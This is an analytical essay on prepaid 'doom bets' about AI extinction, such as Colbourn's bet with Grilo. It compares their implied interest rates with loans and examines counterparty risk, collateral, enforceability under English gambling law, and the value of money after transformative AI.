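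Colbourn has agreed to almost the same interest rate with three different people. Although bruce's multiple of 1.5 looks much worse for the optimist than Grilo's 2, bruce earns about as much per year because he gets much of his money back sooner. Colbourn had originally hoped to pay less. His standing offer on X to repay double after five years works out at 14.9% a year.

These are all real rates, while banks usually quote rates that include inflation, so comparing the two directly makes the bets look cheaper than they are. If prices rise by 3% a year, Yudkowsky's 5.5% is equivalent to a bank rate of about 8.6%, and Colbourn's 21% to about 24%. For a small, unsecured 13-year loan, 8.6% is reasonable, and Yudkowsky might well have struggled to find a bank offering less.

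The 2026 bet has nearly four times the interest rate of the first, so it is better for Caplan as long as Colbourn pays. The speed of AI alone doesn't support his claim that a pessimist should prefer it too. Both bets end on the same day, but a pessimist who discounts later money at 2% a year needed to see at least a 35% chance of the end over 13 years to accept the first bet in January 2017, and at least a 46% chance over the remaining 3.7 years to accept the second in April 2026. Someone who raised his estimate for the years before 2030 from 40% to 45% as the technology improved should have taken the first bet and turned down the second.

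### Could Colbourn have borrowed more cheaply?

Zach Stein-Perlman applied the loan argument to Colbourn in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He argued that the bet was bad even judged by Colbourn's own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about 15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate. (That comes to about 10.7% a year.) Stein-Perlman claimed that a proper market for such bets would have offered Colbourn much better terms than repaying double plus inflation in less than four years, and that this market already existed in the form of four-year personal loans.

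Colbourn had heard something similar from a reader called Jason, who suggested that he borrow against his house from a bank instead of a bettor. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He had already applied for a mortgage on the property and failed to get one. In his experience lenders look only at income, even when an applicant has millions in assets, and his income from Airbnb rentals was fairly small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency, and already had such a loan through Aave, a lending service that runs on automated contracts. The rate was about 10% at the time, with no guarantee that it would stay below 15% over five years.

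On these figures, the loans open to him were much cheaper than the bet, though he thought they might not be. At 10% a year, a €10,000 loan grows to about €14,200 over 3.67 years. Even at 15% throughout, it grows to about €16,700, compared with €20,000 plus inflation for the bet.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would end before he had to repay Grilo. The following table shows how the value of the bet and of a 10% loan varies with the borrower's estimate of that chance, assuming he borrows €10,000 for 3.67 years and discounts future money at 5% a year. It treats the 10% as a real interest rate, which overstates the cost of the loan.

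| Chance of the end before repayment | Expected gain from the bet | Expected gain from the loan | Advantage of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −€6,724 | −€1,860 | €4,864 |
| 50% | +€1,638 | +€4,070 | €2,432 |
| 90% | +€8,328 | +€8,814 | €486 |

At Colbourn's 50%, the bet is better than doing nothing, at least if he had good uses for the money, so people who said that no beliefs could make it rational were wrong. The loan is better than the bet at every probability short of certainty, though the difference matters little to a very pessimistic borrower, who hardly expects to repay either.

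The comparison leaves out the risk of a crypto-backed loan. Aave's borrowers have to put up cryptocurrency worth more than they borrow, and they can lose it if its price falls too far. Grilo asked for no security. Another comment suggested that an investor with €20,000 in shares could sell them, spend half the money, and use the other half plus €10,000 of borrowed money to buy the shares back. Colbourn objected that a 50% fall in the market would then trigger a demand for more money. He was right about the danger, because such a fall would wipe out everything the investor had left in the shares. In his scheme for "uninsurance", Jones had guessed that a pessimist without collateral would pay roughly twice the interest of one who had it. Colbourn's rates of 21% without collateral and 10% with it fit that guess, but one borrower's rates are weak evidence for it.

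Colbourn also expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double in real value by 2028 if the world survived. If he was right, selling €10,000 of them to make the donation himself would have cost him more than €20,000 by then, and the bet was cheaper. But this reason for betting has nothing to do with AI. An investor who expected the same returns but didn't fear extinction would have wanted Grilo's money just as much, and he too would have been better off with the loan from Aave.

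A reader called mlsbt defended the bet on other grounds. Unlike interest on a loan, Colbourn's repayment was likely to go to an animal charity, and he might consider some of that money well spent. For the bet to match a 10% loan, he would have to value each euro the charity receives at about 29 cents of his own. Colbourn said he very much approved of Grilo's concern for animals but would have gone ahead whatever Grilo planned to do with the money.

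Grilo had a better answer to the cheaper-loan argument. He thought anyone who wants money now should borrow from banks until the next loan is no better than the bets on offer, and after that raise money both ways. Someone who turns down a bet that would leave him better off because loans are cheaper should therefore be taking out more loans.

The probability of the end comes back into the calculation because it affects how much the pessimist borrows. If he has plenty of cheap credit, he will keep borrowing as long as he expects to gain from it. Lenders charge more as his debts pile up, and he stops when (1 − *p*) × (1 + *b*)^*T* equals (1 + *d*)^*T*, so the rate on his last loan depends on how likely he thinks the end is. The highest multiple he should accept in a bet is (1 + *b*)^*T*, which now equals (1 + *d*)^*T* / (1 − *p*), the multiple at which he would break even if he had no other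 source of money. If he thinks the end has a 50% chance of coming within 3.67 years and discounts later money at 5%, he should be willing to keep borrowing until the rate reaches nearly 27% a year, after which a bet at 21% would look cheap.

Colbourn had not reached that point with Aave, where he said he could extend his loan. On financial grounds alone, he should have done so before paying 21% to anyone else. But he told Grilo that he also wanted to signal his beliefs by staking money on them, and wanted people who dismissed the danger to do the same. A larger loan from Aave would not have sent that signal.

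## What use is money in advance to someone who expects the end?

Whether the pessimist bets or borrows, getting money early helps him only if he can do something worthwhile with it before the end. Yudkowsky doubted that Colbourn could, and the two argued about it on X. Readers continued the argument in the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. One agreed with Yudkowsky that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he firmly locked away the money he would have to repay. Another told Colbourn that he would do better to give a sum to PauseAI himself than to lock up twice as much, "which you will never see again", to get someone else to give it. Colbourn loses the locked-up money either way, because he pays it to the optimist if the world survives and dies without spending it if the world ends.

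Stein-Perlman claimed in the same thread that betting on doom "can't possibly be good for you". He thought people were mistakenly looking at their bankroll instead of their consumption, the money they get to spend. He allowed exceptions for pessimists who plan to spend everything they own before the debt comes due and for those who are really betting on high investment returns.

In 2026 Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, restated the objection as a dilemma. If the pessimist spends the advance, he has only a short, nearly useless time to enjoy it, and the optimist has little reason to expect repayment. If he saves it and adds enough to cover what he will owe, he ties up double the advance until the world ends. Lermen concluded that pessimists should bet on AI policy instead.

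To test the objection, suppose an optimist pays €10,000 and the pessimist will owe €20,000 if the world still exists in 3.67 years, as in Grilo's bet. The pessimist puts the chance of the end at 50%. The table compares his position with what it would be without the bet. It ignores interest and counts a euro as equally valuable whenever he spends it.

| What he does with the advance | If the world ends | If it survives | Average |
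|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it, adds €10,000 that he would otherwise have spent, and repays from the total | −€10,000 | −€10,000 | −€10,000 |
| Spends it and repays from what he earns after the due date | +€10,000 | −€10,000 | €0 |
| Gives it to a cause and repays from what he earns after the due date | €0 | −€20,000 | −€10,000, and the cause has €10,000 |

### Repaying out of savings

If the pessimist is saving to repay the bet, the €10,000 he was paid in advance is still in the bank when the world ends, along with €10,000 of his own that he could have enjoyed. The bet looks fair only when judged by bank balances, as Grilo did in Colbourn's defence when he calculated that receiving €10,000 now with a 50% chance of losing €20,000 later has an expected value of zero.

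Interest changes the size of this loss. Let *A* be the advance and *G* the factor by which his savings grow, in real terms, before the due date. To have *mA* ready by then, he must set aside *mA*/*G* today. The bet therefore changes the amount he can spend before the end by

*A* − *mA*/*G* = *A* × (1 − *m*/*G*)

At a real return of 5% a year, *G* is about 1.20 over 3.67 years, and a pessimist who has promised to repay double can spend about €6,700 less than if he had never bet. He can spend more only if *G* is greater than *m*, which here means his savings must more than double. This is Stein-Perlman's exception for high returns. A salary doesn't help if it arrives before the due date, because he could have spent that too.

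The objection applies only if the end kills the saver or makes his money worthless. In a 2012 Econlib post on "uninsurance", Garett Jones tells someone pessimistic about US government bonds that if he is right, "12 years later you get to keep the money." This is no use to someone who expects to be dead by then, but someone who expects the bonds to collapse will still be alive and can meanwhile keep the money in something that holds its value.

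Colbourn's answer to Yudkowsky's point was that he planned to hold about half of his wealth for more than five years anyway, because he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of lasting that long. Similarly, a commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* argued that even someone who is 95% sure the universe will disappear overnight should plan for the 5% chance that it won't, because he would then want his retirement savings.

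Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 that he would save in case the world survives, whether or not he bets. If he promises it to an optimist in return for €10,000 now, he has an extra €10,000 to use in the meantime and loses nothing if the world ends. The claim that he gains nothing is therefore too strong. But he could instead take €10,000 out of his savings. If the world then survived, he would still have the other €10,000, whereas after the bet he would have nothing. Once again, the bet is better only if his savings more than double.

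### Spending it before the end

Caplan assumes that the pessimist will spend the advance and so have "extra spending money during the Last Days". The benefit is small for the sums Caplan has paid. Colbourn's $250 comes to less than 20 cents a day until 2030, and Yudkowsky's $100 came to about two cents a day over thirteen years. *You can't really bet on doom* mocks the idea that Yudkowsky would use the time to have "as much fun as humanly possible with $100". One reader of Caplan's announcement wondered why pessimists weren't betting much more, since it seemed an easy way to enjoy the end times.

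The idea is less silly with €10,000. A reader of Grilo's post imagined someone who puts the chance of doom by 2027 at 90%, doubts that anything can prevent it, and wants to go on holiday. Lermen is too dismissive of this person. The optimist pays at the start, so if the end comes three years later, the pessimist has three years to take the holiday.

The table assumes that he values every euro equally, which makes the bet look better than it is. Suppose he normally spends €30,000 a year, spreads the advance evenly over the 3.67 years, and later repays the whole €20,000 out of a single year's spending. Suppose also that his well-being each year is the square root of what he spends. The advance adds about €2,700 to each year's spending and raises his yearly score from 173 to 181, for a total gain of about 28 points. The repayment leaves him €10,000 to live on for a year, which lowers that year's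 score from 173 to 100. He can expect to gain only if he puts the chance of the end above 61%, compared with 50% when all euros count the same. If he could repay €4,000 a year for five years instead, the figure would fall to about 53%.

Another commenter thought that repaying in instalments made more sense for Colbourn too, if he earned enough to keep up with them. But they pointed out that this suits someone who works for a living, and Colbourn lived mainly off investments. An investor who has money for later instalments could have spent it before the end.

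Even a pessimist with a salary may not benefit from being paid in advance if he must pay on the day the bet is decided, because he has to save for it. To have €20,000 ready after 3.67 years, he could put aside about €5,450 a year. If the world ended halfway through, he would have saved €10,000 and spent the €10,000 advance, so the bet would have gained him nothing. If it ended just before the due date, he would have spent €10,000 less than if he had never bet. Unless he starts saving late, he benefits only if the world ends in the first half of the period.

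In reply to Lermen, a reader proposed giving the pessimist a year after the bet is decided before he has to pay. He could then spend everything he has and, if he turned out to be wrong, use that year to earn the money. Someone else couldn't see how this differed from setting the date of the bet a year later. The answer was that the bet would still be decided on the original date, and the extra year would only give the pessimist time to rebuild his bank balance from zero.

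Both readers were partly right. If extinction is the only way the world can end, the payments are identical under the two arrangements, because nobody can collect if humanity dies out during the extra year. The delay does help a pessimist who fears a particular date. A believer in the Maya prophecy could have spent all his money by December 21, 2012, and started saving on the 22nd, knowing that he had been wrong. AI pessimists have no such date. A 50% risk spread evenly over 3.67 years is about 17% a year, so a pessimist who survives to the deadline may still think he has a 17% chance of dying before he has to pay. He would still rather save during that year than during the previous three and a half, because most of the danger he feared has passed by then.

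The delay reduces the optimist's return. Doubling his money in 4.67 years instead of 3.67 lowers his implied interest rate from 21% to 16%, and to keep the higher rate he would have to ask for about 2.4 times his money back. He would also be relying on someone with nothing left at the deadline to repay him. A pessimist who takes home €60,000 a year could repay €20,000 within twelve months by living on two thirds of his pay, but one who takes home €30,000 would struggle. The reader who proposed the delay admitted that people might find it hard to earn money by then. If everyone survives but AI has taken most of the jobs, the pessimist owes the full amount after losing the income he was counting on to repay it.

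### Giving it to a cause

Colbourn made the bet mainly because he thought it would help reduce the chance of doom, and Grilo's €10,000 went straight to PauseAI. A baffled reader called this a "sure-loss situation", since Colbourn would have to pay if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Someone replied that if the donation prevented the catastrophe, Colbourn would value that far more than the money he had to repay.

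In the example, the pessimist has a 50% chance of owing €20,000, so his expected repayment is €10,000. If he counts only himself and his family, and values their survival at €10 million, the donation must cut the risk of the end by at least one in a thousand to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from €10,000. If he cares about all 8.3 billion people and values each life at only €1,000, a cut of one in 830 million is enough. Someone who trusts calculations with probabilities that small will find the donation easy to justify, as long as he is confident that the campaign lowers the risk instead of raising it. His own later income then matters mainly because he has promised to repay. He will need €20,000 on top of his living expenses, and unlike the pessimist who took the holiday, he has not personally benefited from the advance.

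This is a good argument for donating, but it doesn't explain why he needs an optimist's money to do it. Colbourn claimed that a given sum was worth far more to PauseAI immediately than twice as much in 2028. His pessimism explains part of this. If the world has a 50% chance of ending first, a donation planned for 2028 has a 50% chance of doing any good, so it would need to be twice as large to match one made now. To justify "far more", he must also think that early money achieves more than late money even if the world survives. That is plausible for a campaign to stop companies from building something they have not built yet.

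Under the general rule for such choices in Grilo's post, donors should move money from the worst years to the best until an extra euro does equal good in each. A comment in the thread adds that the good done in a future year should be multiplied by the chance of surviving until then. By this rule, Colbourn's claim is a reason to give away his savings immediately, or at least any he was keeping for later donations. If a euro given now does far more good than two given in 2028, waiting makes sense only if his investments will much more than double by then.

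Suppose he has €20,000 invested at a real return of 5% a year and wants some of it for himself if the world survives. He could direct the optimist's €10,000 to PauseAI, let his savings grow to about €23,900, and have €3,900 left after repaying. Or he could skip the bet and give PauseAI about €16,700 of his own money. The remaining €3,300 would grow to the same €3,900 by 2028, and PauseAI would get two thirds more than with the bet.

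Stein-Perlman made the same suggestion and added that if Colbourn couldn't afford to donate the money himself, Grilo should worry whether Colbourn would have it four years later. There are innocent reasons for being unable to donate immediately, since a house or shares in a private company can take a long time to sell. But Colbourn said he could sell his rental house if necessary to cover even a $250,000 bet. Someone willing to sell a house in 2028 to settle a bet, and who thinks money is much more useful now, has a strong reason to sell it now.

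His other defence was that he expected to more than double his investments if the world survived. He thought this would take only one in ten of his start-ups doing extremely well, or cryptocurrency more than doubling again. The formula supports him if he is right, but he would owe a fixed sum whatever his investments returned. If he held ten start-ups, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a huge success, the chance that none succeeded would be 35%. He would then owe €20,000 just when his savings had done badly. If several succeeded, he would be rich and would hardly notice the money the bet had saved him. High expected returns are therefore a weaker reason to bet than the average suggests. They also give him a reason to keep investments he wants for himself, but not to hold back money he means to give to PauseAI, unless he expects much more than a doubling.

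The bet brought Colbourn attention that a quiet donation could not have. He said it would be a win if interest in the bet got even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did, and he thought a smaller sum would have had less effect because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. If the world survives, the bet will leave him €20,000 poorer in 2028. Giving away €10,000 of his own money would have left him about €12,000 poorer, assuming a 5% return, so the publicity will have cost him about €8,000. That may be good value for a campaigner, but only if the publicity persuades people.

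Kokotajlo, who is also very worried about AI, did not think small advance payments were much use even for reducing the risk. In *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020), he put about a 50% chance on a "point of no return" by 2030, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome. Money was valuable to him only before that point, which might come well before anyone died. A reader asked whether he would still want money for himself and his loved ones if the decline afterwards was slow. He replied that he would probably get by, and that it wouldn't matter much if he didn't, so he had no interest in money to spend on himself.

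He did want to reduce the risk, but he already had enough money to continue his research and thought he would need much more to do significantly more good. He asked for ideas that would make him a million dollars or multiply his savings by ten. He lacked knowledge of what to do and capable people to help do it, and he doubted that he could buy either. He wondered about trading effort with people who expected AI to take longer. They would act on his forecast for five years, and he would act on theirs afterwards. If he was right about what he lacked, an advance of $100 or even €10,000 would have been little use to him, however pessimistic he was.

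In one of the replies, Andy Jones suggested charitable funders as a source of larger sums. He argued that lenders will rarely advance much more than a borrower can pledge, but charitable funders will pay for a convincing plan to make the world safer, and they want results instead of repayment. He named the Long-Term Future Fund, which had received most of Grilo's donations before the bet. A pessimist whose plan appeals to such a fund has little reason to promise anyone double. Jones thought a plan that failed to convince the funders probably needed more work. That is too confident, since funders can be wrong and may avoid political campaigns. A pessimist they turn down might still reasonably want an optimist's money if he has no savings of his own to give.

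## What makes the pessimist pay if the world survives?

Unlike a charitable funder, an optimist who makes a prepaid bet hopes to get back double what they paid. Writing on Econlib, Garett Jones warned would-be sellers of his "uninsurance" that "your barrier to riches isn't the apocalypse, it's your own trustworthiness." Every loan carries counterparty risk, the chance that the other side will not or cannot pay, but the risk is greater when the borrower expects the world to end.

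### Why sincere pessimists make bad debtors

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist wants the money early because he expects the world to end, and the same belief gives him a reason to have none left on the due date. Most bank borrowers have no such reason, so a bank can judge them by their income and debts. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal wrote that a diehard believer would be "judgment proof", a legal term for a debtor who owns nothing a court could take. He might give everything to his church or spend it in Las Vegas. If the world survived, he could declare bankruptcy, and the winner would get nothing even if the believer later earned plenty.

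Suppose a pessimist has €100,000 to divide between the years before the due date and the years after it, and that his well-being in each period is the square root of what he spends. If he puts the chance of the end at *p* and ignores interest and the debt, he does best to keep a share of (1 − *p*)² / [1 + (1 − *p*)²] for the later years. That is €50,000 if he is sure the world will survive, €20,000 if he puts the chance of the end at 50%, and about €1,000 if he puts it at 90%. A debt of €20,000 would take everything he had kept in the second case, and he would have too little to pay it in the third.

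The optimist can't solve this by asking for a higher multiple. Another reader in 2007 pointed out that someone certain the world will end on April 1 should be willing to promise any amount on April 2 in return for almost nothing. In an ordinary bet on extinction, the optimist can safely promise a million dollars, because nobody could collect it. When the optimist pays in advance, the pessimist can promise large sums she never expects to owe, so the people who most readily agree to repay ten times the advance may be the least likely to do it. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 discussion of Jones's idea, concluded that believing in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. Another thought the believer could still work off the debt, unless she went bankrupt.

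In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, a reader called Sam applied the point to Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's credit risk was "nontrivially related to his devotion" to the idea that AI threatens humanity. Sam didn't consider default especially likely, but he expected Caplan to revise his opinion of Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the danger from AI became clearer. Credit risk hardly matters for $200, which almost anyone with an income can pay, but it matters much more for €20,000.

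A pessimist who has the money may also prefer to keep it. In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a reader, Sasha, argued that this would be rational for anyone who expected to die within four years. Sasha reasoned that a selfish pessimist should care little about a couple of years of bad reputation, while an altruistic one should spend everything on preventing the catastrophe and worry about his reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survived. Colbourn answered that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that even at 90% he would reject this attitude, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger.

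Grilo had wondered whether Colbourn might keep the €20,000 to fight AI risk. He decided that the world would look about as risky in 2028 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would not be much more worried and would pay. But Colbourn was already worried enough in 2024 to think that PauseAI should have money immediately. Grilo is therefore relying on Colbourn's honesty, because if Colbourn feels the same in January 2028, he will have the same reason to send PauseAI €20,000 instead of paying Grilo.

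### How much trust is enough?

The optimist doesn't need to be certain of repayment. Let *q* be the share of the repayment he expects to receive if the world survives. The bet does as well as an investment with a real return of *r* when

*q* × *m* = (1 + *r*)^*T*, or *q* = (1 + *r*)^*T* / *m*

Grilo's threshold of 60% comes from this formula, with *r* at 5% and *m* at 2. He would break even if he had a 60% chance of full payment, or if he were certain to get €12,000 of the €20,000. The same calculation gives quite different thresholds for the other published bets.

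| Bet | Share of the repayment the optimist must expect, if he could earn 2% | If he could earn 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 65% | 94% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 54% | 60% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 70% | 74% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 54% | 60% |

If Caplan could have earned 5% elsewhere, he had to be almost sure in 2017 that Yudkowsky or an heir would pay him thirteen years later. Grilo could accept far more doubt because his bet offered a much higher annual return. His 60% allows for about a 13% chance of default each year, which is high for a borrower with assets.

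Grilo expected to receive 90% of the repayment. Colbourn had told him that, barring upheaval from AI, he expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027. Even at the bottom of that range, the debt would be a little over 4% of Colbourn's wealth. Grilo subtracted the €10,000 he had paid from the €18,000 he expected, and calculated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. If he would otherwise have left the money in shares, he should have subtracted about €12,000, which lowers the gain to roughly $6,500. On these assumptions, the bet is still a good one for him.

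### Reputation, friends and enemies

Colbourn preferred to pledge his reputation as security, saying he valued it more than the sums at stake. He once offered to let the other side trash it publicly if he failed to pay. This kind of pledge doesn't reduce what the pessimist can spend before the end, because he couldn't have sold his reputation anyway. But it protects the optimist only if the pessimist cares about his reputation afterwards, and Colbourn accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word.

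People do make large bets secured only by reputation. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Ho alone could owe $200,000, yet the terms rule out locking up funds and call the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". This takes less trust than a prepaid bet, since nobody pays until the result is known. If Ho defaulted, the two men betting against him would miss their winnings but keep their stakes, whereas an optimist whose opponent defaults on a prepaid bet also loses the advance.

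Colbourn found that paying in donations "makes things a lot easier". Grilo was more confident of repayment because Colbourn had an altruistic motive. Sending €10,000 to an organisation also felt to Grilo much like the big donations he was used to making, and was easier to justify to his family. Donations can also reduce the optimist's loss if the pessimist defaults. If Grilo thought a euro given to PauseAI did as much good as 30 cents given to an animal charity, he would regard only 70% of the advance as at risk, and his threshold would fall from 60% to 42%. However, the pessimist can't spend the donated money on himself.

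This works best between people who like each other's causes, but Colbourn had meant to bet "with enemies, not friends". He hoped to bet against an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, someone who wants faster AI development. He thought a bet with someone hostile to his concerns would send a stronger signal than one with someone who merely considered the risk smaller. An accelerationist would probably see a donation to PauseAI as harmful, and has less reason to trust Colbourn. His two large bets are with members of the Effective Altruism Forum, while Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, risked only $250. Three bets are weak evidence, but they are consistent with trust limiting the stakes.

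### The trouble with collateral

An optimist who doesn't trust the pessimist can ask for collateral. The simplest form is escrow, in which a third party holds the money and pays the optimist on the due date. If the pessimist must put the full €20,000 in escrow, he deposits the whole advance plus €10,000 of his own. As with saving to repay the debt, he has less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* objected that the pessimist might as well sell his collateral and skip the bet.

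A smaller deposit is a compromise. Each euro in escrow is a euro the pessimist can't spend, but it also reduces how likely voluntary payment must be for the optimist to accept the bet. The following table assumes an advance of €10,000, a repayment of €20,000 and Grilo's 5% return. It also assumes that a pessimist who defaults pays nothing beyond the security and that money in escrow only keeps up with inflation.

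| Security | Extra money the pessimist can spend before the end | Chance of voluntary payment the optimist needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | 60% |
| €5,000 in escrow | €5,000 | 47% |
| €10,000 in escrow | €0 | 20% |
| €20,000 in escrow | −€10,000 | 0% |
| A claim on a house, with a 50% chance of recovering the full debt | €10,000 | 20% |

The house is better collateral than cash because its owner can use it while it secures the debt. gwern wrote on Econlib that you need somewhere to live before the apocalypse, and with a mortgage you have both the house and the money. Even if the optimist thinks a claim on the house has only a 50% chance of working, it protects him as well as €10,000 in escrow would, and the pessimist can use the whole advance.

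That benefit depends on what he would otherwise do with the house. Someone who could sell it, rent a flat and spend the proceeds gives up part of that option by pledging the house, but a pessimist who wants to stay put and can't get a bank loan gives up very little. Colbourn partly fits the second case, since banks had refused to lend against his rental house, though he could have sold it.

Cryptocurrency was less suitable. Colbourn considered a smart contract, a program that would hold his coins and pay out automatically, but he would have to lock up €80,000 worth to guarantee €20,000 after a 75% fall in their price. He pointed out that he would get the surplus back if the world survived. If it ended, he would have lost the use of €80,000 to receive €10,000. He would also have to trust the program, as he would an escrow holder.

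Instalments reduce the risk without locking anything up. *Loans are bets on doom* compares a prepaid bet to a balloon loan, in which the borrower pays everything at the end. A balloon lender recovers nothing if the borrower defaults before then, whereas an ordinary lender would already have recovered something, so balloon lenders usually want a mortgage on land. Colbourn's agreement with bruce is safer for bruce than a single final payment, because the first instalment returns 62.5% of the advance after about sixteen months. If bruce had been sure of that instalment and could earn 5% elsewhere, he would have needed only a 54% chance of receiving the second. But the early instalment gave Colbourn less time to use much of the money.

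### Would a court enforce the bet?

Colbourn offered a rental house in Manchester as collateral. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract using the house to secure the bet would probably be unenforceable, though Colbourn did not give the lawyer's reasons.

In England, the pessimist can no longer escape the debt on the grounds that the contract is a wager. According to HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, gambling debts in England, Wales and Scotland were unenforceable until September 1, 2007, when the Gambling Act came into force. Section 335 of the Act reads: "The fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement." The gambling must be lawful, and wagers are still void in Northern Ireland.

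English courts can refuse to enforce a wager for the same reasons as any other contract. The official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* list lack of intention, mistake and illegality as examples. Lack of intention could be a problem for informal bets, because a judge might ask whether the bettors meant to create a legal debt. Yudkowsky described the detailed terms of his bet with Caplan as part of a "semiformal understanding", and Grilo and Colbourn signed theirs by having their names typed into a forum post.

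Section 335 also leaves in place any rule against unlawful contracts that isn't specifically about gambling, and a bet secured on a house looks very much like a mortgage. Jason, the reader who had suggested a bank loan, warned Colbourn and Grilo that the implied interest might count as usury in some places and that the deal might break the rules on mortgage lending. Those rules require formalities so that borrowers understand what they are signing and other lenders know who has first claim on the property. He added that creditors often struggle to force the sale of someone's main home. This was less of a concern for Colbourn, who lived elsewhere, but he and Grilo would still have needed a lawyer. The fees might be worth paying for a $250,000 bet but would use up a large share of a €10,000 one.

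bruce tried to get around these doubts with a conditional gift deed, using a template by Tyrone-Jay Barugh. In English law, a deed can make a promise binding even if the person who makes it receives nothing in return. The document therefore doesn't need to describe a stake or a loan. A court might still decide that bruce's donation and Colbourn's promised gift were halves of one bargain. bruce chose the deed because it was the easiest option available to him, and he warned that it was no guarantee of enforceability.

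He also suggested fixing the repayment in shares of the US stock market instead of cash, though he didn't know how this would affect enforcement. Repayment in shares would make default less likely in a crash, because the debt would shrink along with the pessimist's investments, but the optimist would bear the loss.

Whether the bet is legally enforceable can also matter to the pessimist's heirs. HMRC lets an estate deduct a gambling debt before inheritance tax is calculated only if the creditor could legally enforce it. Heirs who honoured an unenforceable debt might therefore pay it out of taxed money.

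The law is of little use for enforcing the smallest bets. The terms that Caplan published for his 2026 bet mention no collateral or escrow, and suing Colbourn over $500 would probably cost more than he could recover. If Colbourn had spent everything by 2030, Caplan could collect little even if he won in court.

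## What is a winning worth after transformative AI?

Even if the debtor pays in full, the money may be much less useful by then. After extinction, money is worth nothing. If people survive transformative AI and goods become extremely abundant, an extra dollar may make little difference to anyone. But if the economy grows very fast while a few people own most of it, money could matter more than it does now.

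AI's effect on a bet depends on how much good a dollar does the winner after AI has transformed the economy, compared with a dollar of the same buying power in a world where it hasn't. This ratio, *v*, is 0 after extinction, close to 0 for someone who already has everything they want, and above 1 for someone with no savings who has lost their job to a machine.

### Will money still matter?

OpenAI used to tell investors in its for-profit arm that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also warned that they could lose everything and that the company might never make a profit. Companies have legal reasons to give such warnings, and OpenAI said only that the future role of money was uncertain, not that money would be useless.

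The warning no longer appears in OpenAI's *Our structure*. Since October 2025 all of OpenAI's shareholders have owned ordinary stock, and the nonprofit that controls the company will get extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The people who negotiated those terms cannot have been sure that money would be worthless by 2040.

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will very probably still matter after AGI, though he had often heard people say it won't. Even enormous abundance is finite, he reasoned, so buyers and sellers will still need prices unless a single AI plans the whole economy. He also expected money to become more effective at getting results, because anyone who can pay for the chips could run another copy of the best AI engineer. Today, rich people struggle to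 recognise the best engineers, many of whom care too much about their own projects to work on someone else's. He expected most people to lose their wages, and with them the usual way to become rich or influential.

He did not expect the losers to go hungry. He calculated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gifts could reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. That wouldn't take long if the economy doubled every few months. He worried that society would stop changing, with a permanent ruling class. This is a good reason to think that capital will bring power, but it doesn't follow that someone who wins $1,000 will need the money much.

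One reader argued that someone who saves half his income today gives up a nice house for a cheap flat, whereas someone who owns half a planet and has superintelligent servants would gain very little from owning the whole planet. Another reader answered that the other half would matter a great deal if it paid for living twice as long. The two had different wants in mind. The desire for comfort is easy to satisfy, so *v* is close to zero for a winner who wants only comfort and already has it, but someone who wants galaxies, or influence over what other people do with them, always has a use for more money.

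In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further than Laine. They argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Until now, owners have needed workers to use their equipment. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate equipment, the return on it falls and wages rise. In rich countries, this has helped keep the owners' share of income between about 20% and 40%. If robots can use the equipment, adding more stays useful and the owners' share approaches 100%.

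Many people own very little that would gain value from automation. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with savings tend to hold them in a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain much less from automation than company shares would.

The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most studies have found that firms can't replace workers with machines easily enough for inequality to spiral in this way. Thomas Piketty is the French economist who argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel agree with Albrecht about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates. They think full automation would change the result, but data from an economy that still needs workers can't confirm or rule that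 out.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economists debating AI often leave key assumptions unstated. An important one here is that human owners will keep their property. Scott Alexander gave several reasons why they might not keep it, or might not care, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on Astral Codex Ten. Superintelligent AI could make property meaningless, or there could be nothing left to buy except prestige goods such as land on Earth and old art. He thought it pretty likely that voters would tax fortunes away, since there would be no more need to reward work.

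Without redistribution, the same boom could make money much more valuable to some winners than to others. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings could be unable to support themselves if they lost their jobs. A former employee in that position might find $40,000 more useful than ever, while someone who had bought AI shares early might hardly notice it. Bettors therefore can't use one value of *v* for everyone.

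### What inflation adjustment leaves out

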